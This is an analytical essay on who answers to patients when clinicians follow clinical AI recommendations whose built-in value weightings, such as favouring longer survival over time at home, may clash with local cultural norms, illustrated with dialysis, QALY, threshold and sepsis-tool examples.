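# Accountability gaps when clinicians follow AI recommendations across communities with different cultural or social norms

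## What AI recommendations, social norms and accountability mean in a clinic

Hospitals increasingly use software that proposes a diagnosis, treatment, referral or place in the queue, which a clinician then accepts or rejects. The people who build this software decide, sometimes without noticing, which outcomes count as good and how much each one counts, and communities differ on these judgments. An accountability gap is a situation in which an explanation or redress is due but no person or body fully meets the conditions for giving it. A patient may face such a gap when a clinician follows the software's advice in a community that would have weighed the outcomes differently. Philosophers disagree about whether these gaps exist.

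In an invented case, two women of 79 in different towns have the same advanced kidney disease, and neither is fit for a transplant. Both clinics use the same program, which correctly predicts that starting dialysis now will lengthen each woman's life slightly, and recommends it. In the first town, people think any added week is worth having, and the woman's family is grateful. In the second, people think the old should spend their last months at home. The woman there starts dialysis too, because her doctor follows the recommendation, and she spends much of her remaining time on a ward. When her daughter asks why, the doctor can tell her what the program predicted, but not why a little more life mattered more than time at home, because he never made that judgement and nothing on the screen showed that anyone had.

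The trade-off in this story resembles a real one. Stanford Medicine (2024) reported that older adults who were not healthy enough for a transplant gained roughly a week of life by starting dialysis at a set level of kidney function instead of waiting, but spent an average of two more weeks in hospitals or care facilities, on top of the dialysis sessions. Haemodialysis typically takes four hours, three times a week, according to the British trial protocol *Preparing for responsive management versus preparing for renal dialysis*. The Stanford estimate comes from an observational study of 20,440 people (HealthDay, *Modest Gains in Life Expectancy Seen for Dialysis in Older Adults*, 2024), and other data make dialysis look far better. In *Survival of Older Adults Choosing Dialysis or Conservative Kidney Management* (2026), patients who chose dialysis lived a median of 53 months from the decision,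 compared with 32 months for those who chose conservative care although doctors thought them suitable for dialysis. But those patients chose their own treatment, and fitter people may well choose dialysis. Better studies could settle the size of the benefit, but not how much time at home it is worth.

### Who stands behind a recommendation

Such software is generally called clinical decision support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) cites a broad description that includes computerised reminders and documentation templates as well as diagnostic support. The term "AI recommendation" is narrower and means the output of a decision support system that proposes a diagnosis, treatment, referral or priority, which the clinician may accept or reject.

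The developer chooses the data and the goal. Researchers at Imperial College London, for example, built the AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. They chose to train it to avoid deaths (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health care*). Few people would object to that goal in intensive care, but it gives no weight to what a patient goes through to survive.

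The FDA may never have reviewed the tool. It had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, according to Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. But a 2016 US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One condition, in the statutory text quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves and need not rely primarily on the recommendation. Since January 2026 the FDA has also refrained from enforcing device rules against tools that offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). That test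 presupposes agreement about which course of care is appropriate, and the towns of the two women with kidney disease would disagree about that.

The hospital buys the tool and sets the workload of the people who use it, and the clinician makes the final choice. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a review of AI in gastroenterology, describes responsibility as distributed across all these parties but places ultimate responsibility with clinicians and their institutions. These two statements are in some tension, and much of the argument about accountability is over how to reconcile them.

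### Three ways a tool can fail when it moves

An AI tool can make inaccurate predictions when a hospital uses it outside the setting where it was developed. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that models validated in well-funded academic centres may not work for rural patients without recalibration, because patients, workflows and disease rates differ.

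The hospital may also lack the treatment the AI recommends. In *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (2019), the legal scholar Price observes that a hospital can easily follow advice to give one tablet instead of another if it has both, but needs a skilled surgeon to follow advice to perform a complicated operation. Developers mostly train medical AI in places that have such surgeons, and Price adds that poorer settings often lack the data the software would need to adjust.

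Norm mismatch occurs when a recommendation rests on a weighting of outcomes, or a view of who decides, that the patient or community does not share. It can occur even when the predictions are accurate and the treatment is available, because different priorities can lead to different advice on the same medical facts. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) recounts a demonstration in which a researcher gave GPT-4, an early OpenAI language model, the case of a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. The model recommended growth hormone when told to take the view of a paediatric endocrinologist, but produced a scientific rationale for refusing it when told to take an insurer's view.

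The main concern here is norm mismatch, and the other two failures matter mostly because they are easy to mistake for it. A rough test for norm mismatch is whether the advice would still be wrong for this patient if the predictions were perfect and the hospital were fully equipped.

Published studies often don't separate problems of accuracy, availability and values. TUN's *Why Most Medical AI Fails in Clinics* reports on what the researcher Zitnik and colleagues call "contextual errors", answers that sound right but don't fit the patient. The article traces many of them to training data that lack regional disease patterns (a problem of accuracy), local treatment options (a problem of availability) and the practical barriers that patients face. We therefore can't tell from a count of contextual errors how many came from a clash of values. *ETHICS of AI Adoption and Deployment in Health Care*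 (2025) lists the neglect of cultural beliefs and health priorities as a separate problem, and recommends more diverse datasets and local partnerships. Data on what local people prefer would help, but somebody would still have to decide that those preferences should set the weights.

### Norms between and within communities

Norms are a community's shared expectations about what counts as good care, who decides and what patients are told. Researchers have documented the differences most plainly in cancer care. In China, doctors often inform the family first, and the family decides whether to tell the patient. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, interviewed 41 relatives of patients at five hospitals in Jiangsu province. One family asked the doctor to describe a tumour as just a lump, and another presented chemotherapy as medicine to help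 the body recover. Software that printed "cancer" on a treatment plan for the patient would undo such an arrangement without anyone having decided to disclose the diagnosis.

People in China disagree about this practice, though, so it would be a mistake to call it the Chinese norm. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing in which 70.5% supported telling patients directly, but 72.1% left the decision to families in practice. They also cite a meta-analysis in which 89.6% of patients wanted to know their diagnosis and half of relatives concealed it. They attribute the practice partly to treatment costs, scarce resources and a wish to avoid conflict, so culture only partly explains it. Differences between countries can also be smaller than people assume. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* (2025) reviews a comparison of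 oncologists' attitudes to telling children about their cancer, in which 16.3% of Japanese doctors and 6.9% of American doctors deferred to the family.

People also differ over how much comfort or money they would give up for a longer life. A 2011 study, summarised in *What are the palliative and end-of-life care needs and preferences of people* (2026), asked American patients with lung or colorectal cancer whether they would spend all their personal resources to extend life. It found that 80% of Black patients were willing to, compared with 72% of Asian patients, 69.1% of Hispanic patients and 54.1% of White patients. In *Preferences for End-of-Life Care Among Patients With Terminal Cancer in China*, patients were willing to pay the most for better quality of life and somewhat less for extra months, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

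Doctors' views and practices on ending treatment vary with religion and region. *The use of palliative care by people of Islamic faith* (2025) covers a study in which Muslim physicians were more likely than Catholic and non-evangelical Protestant physicians to oppose withholding or withdrawing artificial nutrition and hydration. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a study of patients in 37 European intensive care units who died or had their treatment limited. Doctors withdrew treatment from 5% of these patients in one country and 69% in another. Religion can't explain all of this variation. *Navigating end-of-life decision-making on ECLS discontinuation in children* (2025), a survey of 192 European health professionals about ending mechanical life support, found differences by region and religious affiliation, but also names legislation and the mix of cases as likely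 causes.

Variation within a single community may be the harder problem in adapting a tool to local values. *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness* (2025) reports a survey in which members of the public chose between descriptions of end-of-life care. The largest group wanted the longest survival, regardless of how the patient spent that time. The next largest would accept a shorter life to spend less time in hospital or incapacitated at home. Of two smaller groups, one leaned towards palliative care and the other towards chemotherapy.

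Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, found a similar split in the clinics and wards of one hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Of about 200 patients and relatives, 43% agreed that a physician should withhold information from a patient if a family member asks, and 51% disagreed. Only 11% of the health professionals agreed. (The paper's tables label the whole group as cancer patients, but its breakdown of the sample implies that more than half were relatives, who may be readier to withhold.)

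So a hospital that tuned its software to "the local norm" would still be wrong about many of its patients. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Context is all you need*, argue that a fact about a group may change what a clinician suspects but can't replace a finding about the individual. Their argument is about disease risk, but it also applies to values, because clinicians can ask patients what they want. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation* describes a question that asks dialysis patients whether, if they became very sick, they would want care that extends life as far as possible or care that relieves pain and discomfort. Patients can also answer that they are unsure. Some of the families in Jiangsu, however, would dispute that the patient is the right person to ask.

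### Accountability, answerability, blame and liability

*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) applies the philosopher David Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility to medicine. An action is attributable to someone when it reflects who they are, so that praise or blame fits. For example, a man who speeds home to watch football and runs someone over shows how little he cares about other people's safety. Someone is answerable when others can expect him to explain his actions; Shoemaker's example is a husband who misses his wife's hint about an anniversary present. Accountability concerns *holding* someone responsible for breaking an expectation that defines the relationship, as infidelity does in a marriage. Others may do this by demanding an explanation or imposing a penalty.

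Promoting the patient's interest defines a doctor's relationship with a patient in the same way. Giubilini therefore holds that a doctor who misses an early skin cancer is accountable whether or not she was negligent. She has to explain herself, but a patient, a professional body or a court may accept her explanation.

Someone is accountable for a decision in a clinic when others can justifiably demand that they explain it and accept blame, sanction or a duty of repair for it. Answerability is the part of accountability that involves owing an explanation, and it can hold without blame. Shoemaker treats it as separate from accountability, but Giubilini's doctor is both answerable and accountable. Blame is the judgement that someone acted badly. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and Habli and colleagues point out that liability and moral accountability can each exist without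 the other.

Giubilini draws on the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who holds that people can owe an explanation for something that was not their fault. Kiener discusses a lorry driver who blamelessly kills a child. The driver should still apologise and tell the family what happened, because he caused the death and had an obligation not to run people over. Kiener thinks someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes nothing, because nobody has a duty to guard against vases behind doors.

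The second dialysis patient is a hard case for this account. Her doctor helped cause the weeks on the ward, but whether he was obliged to prevent them depends on whether her best interest includes what she values or only how long she lives. If it includes her values, he is in the same position as the lorry driver and owes her daughter an answer. If it doesn't, he is closer to the person with the vase.

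Many philosophers set two further conditions for blame, which Habli and colleagues trace back to Aristotle. The control condition is that the person had enough influence over the decision. The epistemic condition is that the person understood the decision and its likely results, or should have. Ignorance that comes from recklessness or negligence is no excuse, so a doctor who never read the instructions can't plead it.

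A clinician using an advisory tool meets both conditions for the last step, the choice to act on the recommendation. Habli and colleagues consider this account incomplete, because the clinician can't change how the system reached its output and often can't find out. Norm mismatch makes the epistemic condition even harder to meet. A doctor may know how accurate the predictions are and which measurements drive them, but not know that days at home were given no weight. Such a weighting can be part of the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is considered better than not treating.

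### What each kind of evidence can show

Ethical analysis can define what would count as an accountability gap, but it can't measure how often gaps occur. Studies of deployed systems often report concordance, the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches the choice of local clinicians. Low concordance could come from any of the three failures. Experiments on language models use vignettes, short written cases that test how people or models decide. Researchers can change one detail and see how the advice changes, but no real patient is involved. Interviews record what clinicians fear. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), a consultant psychiatrist expected to be liable for following harmful AI advice and could find nothing in Jordanian law about the hospital's or the software company's share. The interview is good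 evidence that the psychiatrist was worried, but weak evidence of how a court would rule. Mock-jury experiments measure how lay people assign blame when researchers control the facts. Legal rules determine who may have to pay, but can leave open whether anyone owes the patient an explanation.

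## Ethical analysis: how a recommendation departs from the reasons a clinician would give

A patient who asks her doctor why he recommends a treatment can expect reasons that relate to her own life. An AI recommendation also depends on judgments about what is good for patients, but other people made those judgments at several points in the tool's development, before anyone knew who the patient would be.

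### Where values enter a tool

Developers make the most obvious value judgment when they choose the outcome that a tool should improve. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine two patients, Hal and Sal, who have cancer and three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each six more months, with a lot of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs, but Sal's daughter is due to give birth in six months and Sal wants to be there. Chemotherapy is plausibly good for Sal and bad for Hal. A tool trained only to lengthen life would recommend it to both, while one trained only to limit suffering would recommend it to neither. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) calls it "machine paternalism" when developers pick something to maximise and so exclude other things that may matter to the patient. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which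 ranked cancer treatments by length rather than quality of life.

Developers often can't measure the outcome they want, so they train the tool on a substitute. In a well-known example from 2013 to 2015, American hospitals used software to select patients with complex needs for a programme that offered extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that expensive patients were the neediest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

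The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include transport problems, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. In a simulation of selection without the gap in health, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

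Inaccurate forecasts can't explain this problem, because a perfect forecast of cost would have left it in place. Differing values are at most part of the explanation. Many of the people involved presumably wanted to help the sickest patients and chose a poor measure of sickness, although someone who thought the programme existed to save money could defend the choice. Doctors who saw the scores could have corrected for them but barely did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health.

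Tools can also reproduce the values of the experts whose choices they copy. Software that reads chest scans for lung nodules, for example, learns from labelled scans. Only a biopsy can settle whether a nodule is cancer, and many patients never have one. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) explains that experienced doctors therefore label the scans by eye, and that their judgments and standards differ. Some of these differences probably come from skill, but others may reflect what each doctor fears. A radiologist who dreads missing a cancer may mark more shadows as suspicious than one who has seen patients harmed by needless biopsies, and the software will reproduce the habits of whoever labelled the scans. Experts' values can influence treatment recommendations even more, because experts have to decide which treatment counts as correct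 and no test like a biopsy can show whether they were wrong.

A recommendation also can't reflect facts that nobody enters into the software. The American cost software used insurance claims, which list diagnoses, drugs and prices but don't show whether a patient can get a lift to the clinic. Its developers deliberately left out race, but the disparity appeared anyway. The program that recommended dialysis to the two 79-year-old women might use their ages, blood results and other illnesses. It would probably have no field for a two-hour bus journey, a husband with dementia who can't be left alone, or Friday prayers that clash with one of the three weekly sessions. A doctor who knew these things might well advise against dialysis on the same medical facts.

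Language models also pick up values from the people who rate their answers. After training a model on a large body of text, developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. Suppose the raters see two replies to a man whose chemotherapy has stopped working. One lists further drugs to try and the other raises hospice care. If most raters prefer the list of drugs, the model will tend to give later patients similar lists, even though nobody wrote a policy on when to stop treatment. The choice of raters matters because groups want different things from medical advice. The trade article *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* points out that a model could agree with most insurers on a decision and disagree with most patients.

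### The threshold for treating

To turn a prediction into a recommendation, someone has to set a treatment threshold, the risk at which treating becomes worthwhile. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) observe in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that if a model put a man's risk of cancer at 40% and nobody knew whether that was high or low, it couldn't help anyone decide what to do.

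Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the standard way to calculate this threshold, which comes from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Let B be the net benefit of treating a person who has the disease, meaning how much better off that person is with treatment than without it. Let H be the net harm of treating a person who doesn't have the disease, meaning how much worse off that person is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has a probability p of gaining B and a probability 1 − p of costing H. On average it does more good than harm when

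p × B > (1 − p) × H

Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving everything that contains p to the left gives p × (H + B) > H, so the rule is to treat when

p > H / (H + B)

The rule depends only on the ratio of H to B. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule and says that this ratio is typically subjective and that it varies between clinicians and between patients.

In an invented example, a model gives a patient a 0.15 probability of having a disease. People in one community think the benefit of treating a sick person is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one. Their harm-to-benefit ratio (H:B) is 1:9, so the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10 and the right advice is to treat. People in another community care more about the burdens of treatment and put the ratio at 1:3. Their threshold is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so the right advice is not to treat.

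We can check this with 100 such patients, of whom 15 have the disease and 85 don't. Count the harm of treating one healthy person as one unit. The first community values treating a sick person at 9 units, so treating all 100 patients produces 15 × 9 = 135 units of benefit and 85 units of harm. The second community values it at 3 units, so the benefit falls to 15 × 3 = 45 units, while the harm is still 85.

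The two communities can accept the same prediction and still disagree about whom to treat. A more precise model might reduce the number of patients they disagree about. It might, for example, assign 80 of the 100 patients a risk of 0.03 and the other 20 a risk of 0.63. Both communities would then treat only the 20. But they would still disagree about any patient whose risk was between 0.10 and 0.25, and *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and hospital medicine* argues that even the most advanced AI won't remove all clinical uncertainty.

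A perfect diagnostic test would give every patient a probability of 0 or 1, leaving nobody between the thresholds. Disagreement could still arise because the rule assumes that treatment has some net benefit, B, for a person who has the disease. Both 79-year-old women certainly have kidney disease, and the program correctly predicts what dialysis will do for them, but their towns disagree about whether B is greater than zero.

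Djulbegovic and colleagues also give a formula for cases in which the diagnosis is settled and the question is whether to prevent a later event, such as a second blood clot. Treatment is worthwhile when the risk of the event without treatment is higher than

V × h / r

where h is the risk of harm from the treatment, r is the proportion of events that it prevents, and V is how bad the patient thinks the harm is compared with the event. Suppose a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots (these numbers are invented too). A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take the drug if her risk of a clot is above 2.5%. A patient who thinks a bleed is three times as bad should take it only if her risk is above 7.5%. If both have a risk of 5%, the first should take it and the second shouldn't. Better data would improve every number in the formula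 except V.

Researchers who evaluate prediction models have to choose which risk thresholds to consider. Vickers and colleagues use the example of a prostate biopsy. A doctor who recommends a biopsy when the risk of aggressive cancer reaches 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A man with school-age children may want a lower threshold, and a man who dislikes invasive procedures may want a higher one. But the graph in their guide stops at 20%, because they would consider it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand a higher risk before a biopsy. They may be right, but this is a judgment about which preferences are reasonable. A man who wants to wait until 25% may still understand the medicine. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* makes a similar choice for bleeding after tonsil surgery.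 It tests thresholds of up to 20%, which it places below the point where failing to intervene would be unreasonable.

Even a threshold that looks neutral contains a value judgment. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* describes a model that estimates whether an infected wound contains MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. The paper reports the model's performance at a threshold of 0.50, which it calls neutral. It explains that this threshold treats a missed MRSA infection and a false alarm as equally bad, and that it isn't meant as a universal rule for clinical decisions. A hospital that copied the number into its software without reading the explanation would be treating the two errors as equally bad for every patient, which few doctors would defend.

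*Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2022) objects to building thresholds into diagnostic AI because patients differ in how they feel about false alarms and missed diagnoses. A doctor who sees a probability can still ask the patient how she views the risks, but a tool that displays only "treat" has already applied someone's ratio of harm to benefit, which the doctor may be unable to find out.

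### The case of Alice and Bob

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that telling doctors what a tool is for leaves much of this problem unsolved. In their example, an imaginary patient called Alice has advanced cancer and months to live, and she wants to survive until her granddaughter is born in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option for her. He enters her details into a program that maximises quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a measure in which a year of poor health counts for less than a year of good health. The program recommends palliative care. Bob can't find out why, but he follows the recommendation because he knows of studies in which the program's recommendations led to better medical outcomes, on average, than doctors' unaided judgment.

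The program's advice might be right for Alice even though it maximises QALYs and she cares about a particular date, so Bob should not necessarily have ignored it. Suppose that with palliative care she would live for four months at a quality of 0.6, which comes to 2.4 quality-adjusted months. The table shows three possible outcomes of chemotherapy, again with invented numbers.

| What chemotherapy would do | Quality-adjusted months | Option with the most QALYs | What Alice would want if she knew |
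|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months with moderate discomfort (quality 0.3) | 2.1 | Palliative care | Chemotherapy, because she would see the birth |
| Five months with moderate discomfort (quality 0.4) | 2.0 | Palliative care | Palliative care, because she would miss the birth anyway |
| Seven months with severe pain (quality 0.1) | 0.7 | Palliative care | Palliative care, if the pain is more than she can bear |

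Bob would see the same recommendation in all three situations. Following it would be a mistake in the first and correct in the other two, and knowing that the program maximises QALYs doesn't tell him which situation he is in. He also can't assume that the program calculates QALYs, because it is a "black box", meaning that nobody can reconstruct how it gets from a patient's details to its advice. Tests have shown only that the advice usually maximises QALYs.

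Bob must then either ignore the program whenever its goal differs from Alice's, and lose information that could have helped her, or defer to it and impose a decision on her that neither of them can connect to what she wants.

Muralidharan and colleagues think this second problem would remain even if the advice were right. They imagine a doctor who has known his patient for thirty years. He picks a treatment without discussing it with her and tells her to trust him, because he knows what she cares about. He is correct, and she has good reason to believe him. They still find his behaviour authoritarian, because he has treated the decision as his own. In their view, a medical decision has to fit the patient's values, and the patient has to be able to see why it fits.

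That second requirement is a norm about who decides, and not everyone shares it. Some patients would gladly have the doctor of thirty years. Some of the families in Jiangsu who kept a cancer diagnosis from a relative would say that Bob owes his reasons to Alice's children. Their objection changes who should hear the reasons, but Bob would have none to give the children either.

### Why opening the black box is not enough

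Muralidharan and colleagues use a second story about Hal to argue that showing Bob how the program works wouldn't be enough. In this story, a program recommends palliative care for Hal, and the recommendation is examined with LIME, an explanation tool that approximates how a model behaves in cases close to the patient's. LIME shows that the program recommended palliative care largely because Hal plays badminton. In the training data, for some reason, badminton players tended to be people for whom palliative care maximised QALYs. Hal now knows how the program reached its advice, but not whether he should take it. He might reject the advice because the reason sounds silly, even if palliative care would suit him better.

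It would help Hal more to hear that chemotherapy is likely to give him six more months of life but also cause tiredness, nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite. He loves food, so he can see at once why palliative care might suit him. Muralidharan and colleagues think this explanation would be good enough even if the program had never considered appetite. They imagine a second AI system that would produce such arguments for the doctor to check against the medical facts and the patient to check against their own values. If neither finds an argument that holds up, they can reject the recommendation.

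This is persuasive for a single consultation. A doctor and patient who examine a reason and act on it have adopted it as their own, and the doctor can later give it to anyone entitled to ask. But a system that can always produce a plausible argument could also make bad advice look good. In the Harvard demonstration, a doctor who saw only GPT-4's rationale for refusing the boy growth hormone might have found nothing wrong with it. And if a program steers many patients towards cheaper care but gives a respectable reason each time, the pattern might never be visible in separate conversations. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the cost software by comparing its scores with the health of thousands of patients, and they could explain it because they knew what the software predicted. How a tool really works therefore matters a great deal to its auditors, even if it matters less to Hal.

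*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is more favourable to tools like LIME, arguing that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' understanding of a system and help them justify decisions they make with it. That seems right when the explanation reveals something the patient cares about. If LIME had shown that the program gave most weight to Alice's weak heart, Bob might have realised she was unlikely to tolerate chemotherapy, and he could have told her so.

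*Ethics of AI in Medicine* is more optimistic still, arguing that doctors can bridge the gap themselves if they understand a tool's goals, know how it performs on a range of relevant values and talk to patients about what matters to them. This need not contradict the argument about Alice, because a doctor who knows how a tool performs on several values knows much more than one who knows only what it maximises. If Bob could see how long patients like Alice usually live with each treatment and how they feel, he could work out roughly which row of the table she was in. Much of his difficulty arises because the tool gives him a recommendation instead of separate forecasts of survival and discomfort.

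### Do doctors do any better?

Critics of the demand for explanations point out that doctors often can't explain their own judgments either. An experienced clinician may sense that a frail patient won't cope with an operation, without being able to say which signs she relied on or how she weighed them. An equally qualified doctor might disagree. When doctors do give reasons, they may be making them up afterwards. These critics think it would be odd to forbid software from being opaque in a way that we tolerate in people.

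This is a strong objection to anyone who says that a recommendation is acceptable only if we can trace how it came about. It has less force against Muralidharan and colleagues, who ask instead for a reason that the patient can assess. A doctor with a hunch can usually supply one. Alice can ask her doctor, "Would you still say that if all I wanted was to see the baby?" Even if the doctor formed her first opinion by instinct, she can reconsider it and take responsibility for her answer. A program with no input for the birth will give Alice the same advice however often she asks. The objection shows that doctors should meet the same standard. A doctor who quietly assumes that every patient wants to live as long as possible is making the same mistake as a developer who builds that assumption into a tool, and patients may find it no easier to detect.

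### Accuracy and what it is measured against

The philosopher London notes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and underestimate statistical methods. In 2019 he argued that tested accuracy should matter more than explanation in medicine. Doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled them badly. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much of the breast as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Insisting on a simpler model that we can understand harms patients if it misses more disease.

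London doesn't think that accuracy at one task justifies using a tool for another. One of his examples is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other people. The ranking, which critics regarded as a dangerous error, was accurate under normal practice because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. But it would have been disastrous as a guide to who could safely go without intensive care. He would restrict each system to the decisions for which tests have shown that it is accurate.

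London's argument works well when there is a fact to test against. A photograph of a retina either shows damage from diabetes or it doesn't, and a patient has every reason to prefer the system that gets this right more often, whether or not anyone can explain it. But before researchers can call "Palliative care is best for Alice" accurate, they have to decide what counts as best, and in Bob's case they chose QALYs. Even if the studies Bob relies on were flawless, they would show only that the program beats doctors at maximising QALYs. It might be worse than doctors at getting patients to the weddings and births they were hoping to see, and nobody would notice unless a study had recorded those hopes. By London's own standard, Bob is using the program for a task other than the one it was tested on.

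The defenders of accuracy are still right that Alice badly needs the most accurate forecast available, even if it comes from a system that nobody understands. If Bob relies on his own guess about how long she will live with chemotherapy, and the guess is too hopeful, she may spend her last months feeling ill and miss the birth anyway. The defenders of justification are right that no forecast can determine how much discomfort the birth is worth to her, which Bob can find out by asking. If he follows the recommendation without asking, and Alice's family later want to know why she didn't have chemotherapy, he can tell them about the program's good record but not why palliative care was right for her.

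## Ethical analysis: why a gap may open when a recommendation moves between communities

If Bob can't tell Alice's family why palliative care was right for her, they may look for someone else who can. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines there is no such person. He starts with how people assign responsibility for harm caused by ordinary objects. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. A manufacturer transfers control of a machine to its user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do, and responsibility moves with the control.

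A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and the delay proves expensive. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias calls cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them, a "responsibility gap".

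His medical example fits this theory less well but bears more directly on norms. A program looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use in places without a senior pathologist, such as poor rural areas. The programmer made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in exchange. Matthias admits that a false alarm can cause great financial, practical and emotional trouble, but thinks the programmer chose correctly because a missed cancer is more dangerous. The programmer set this balance of errors on purpose and could have set a different one, so the machine's ability to learn has little to do with it. In a village where families sell their land to pay for cancer treatment, people might want a different balance. The health worker who knows the village can't change the balance, which the programmer set without that knowledge.

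The word "gap" may cover more than one kind of problem. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

### A sepsis tool and the doctor's dilemma

Matthias dismisses the idea that an expert could check the cancer program's results, because the clinics that need the program have no expert. Habli and colleagues consider what happens when there is one, using the example of the AI Clinician, the sepsis tool trained to avoid deaths. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and when it progresses to septic shock, more than 40% of patients die in hospital. Doctors have traditionally given fluids, and then drugs if necessary, to keep the patient's mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but they increasingly doubt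 that one target suits everyone. The AI Clinician recommends a range of doses every four hours without aiming for a target pressure. It bases them on 48 items from the patient's electronic record and on what happened to thousands of earlier patients.

In 2020 the developers were still evaluating the tool on past records, without anyone following its advice, and hoped to run trials later. Habli and colleagues therefore argue from how a doctor would relate to such a tool, not from reported harm. They expect the tool to miss things. Patients lose some fluid in ways that no device records, so the program might recommend more fluid for someone who visibly has too much already. A doctor may ignore a bizarre blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the program may treat it as accurate. The program uses only the patient's present state, so it could recommend a sudden change of dose that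 doctors would usually avoid.

Habli and colleagues think that the doctor, who makes the final decision, is left with two bad options. She can work out for herself what the patient needs, in which case the tool adds little, or she can accept the advice blindly, which leaves her with even less control over the treatment and even less understanding of it. Patients tend to trust doctors because they believe doctors wish them well, and a program has no goodwill. If the doctor can't vouch for a recommendation, a patient can reasonably ask why she followed it. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved, including the developers and safety engineers, robustly meets the traditional conditions of accountability for the system's decisions.

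The dilemma is too stark, because a doctor can treat the advice like a colleague's second opinion and look into it only when it surprises her. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 57 of which measured trust. In 11 of these, clinicians' trust matched how good the AI was. In another 10 it did not, often because clinicians accepted bad advice. Selective checking is therefore possible but unreliable, and it depends on the advice looking odd. A doctor can spot the problem when the advice is to give extra fluid to a patient who already has too much, but a recommendation to treat does not look odd just because it rests on an unfamiliar weighting of outcomes.

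### The argument in five steps

This suggests an argument that a gap opens when a tool moves from one community to another:

1. People outside the community decide how the tool weighs one outcome against another.
2. The recommendation doesn't show the weighting.
3. A local clinician accepts the recommendation and signs the order.
4. The patient asks for reasons that relate to what matters in her own life and community.
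5. The developer, the hospital and the clinician each hold only part of the answer.

If all this is true, someone owes the patient an explanation, but nobody can give all of it. In the case of the woman on dialysis whose town would rather have kept her at home, the developer can explain why the program aims at longer survival but has never heard of her. The hospital can say it bought the program because of its good test results. Her doctor can say what the program predicted and what she was like as a person. Her daughter could hear from all three and still not learn why dialysis was right for her mother.

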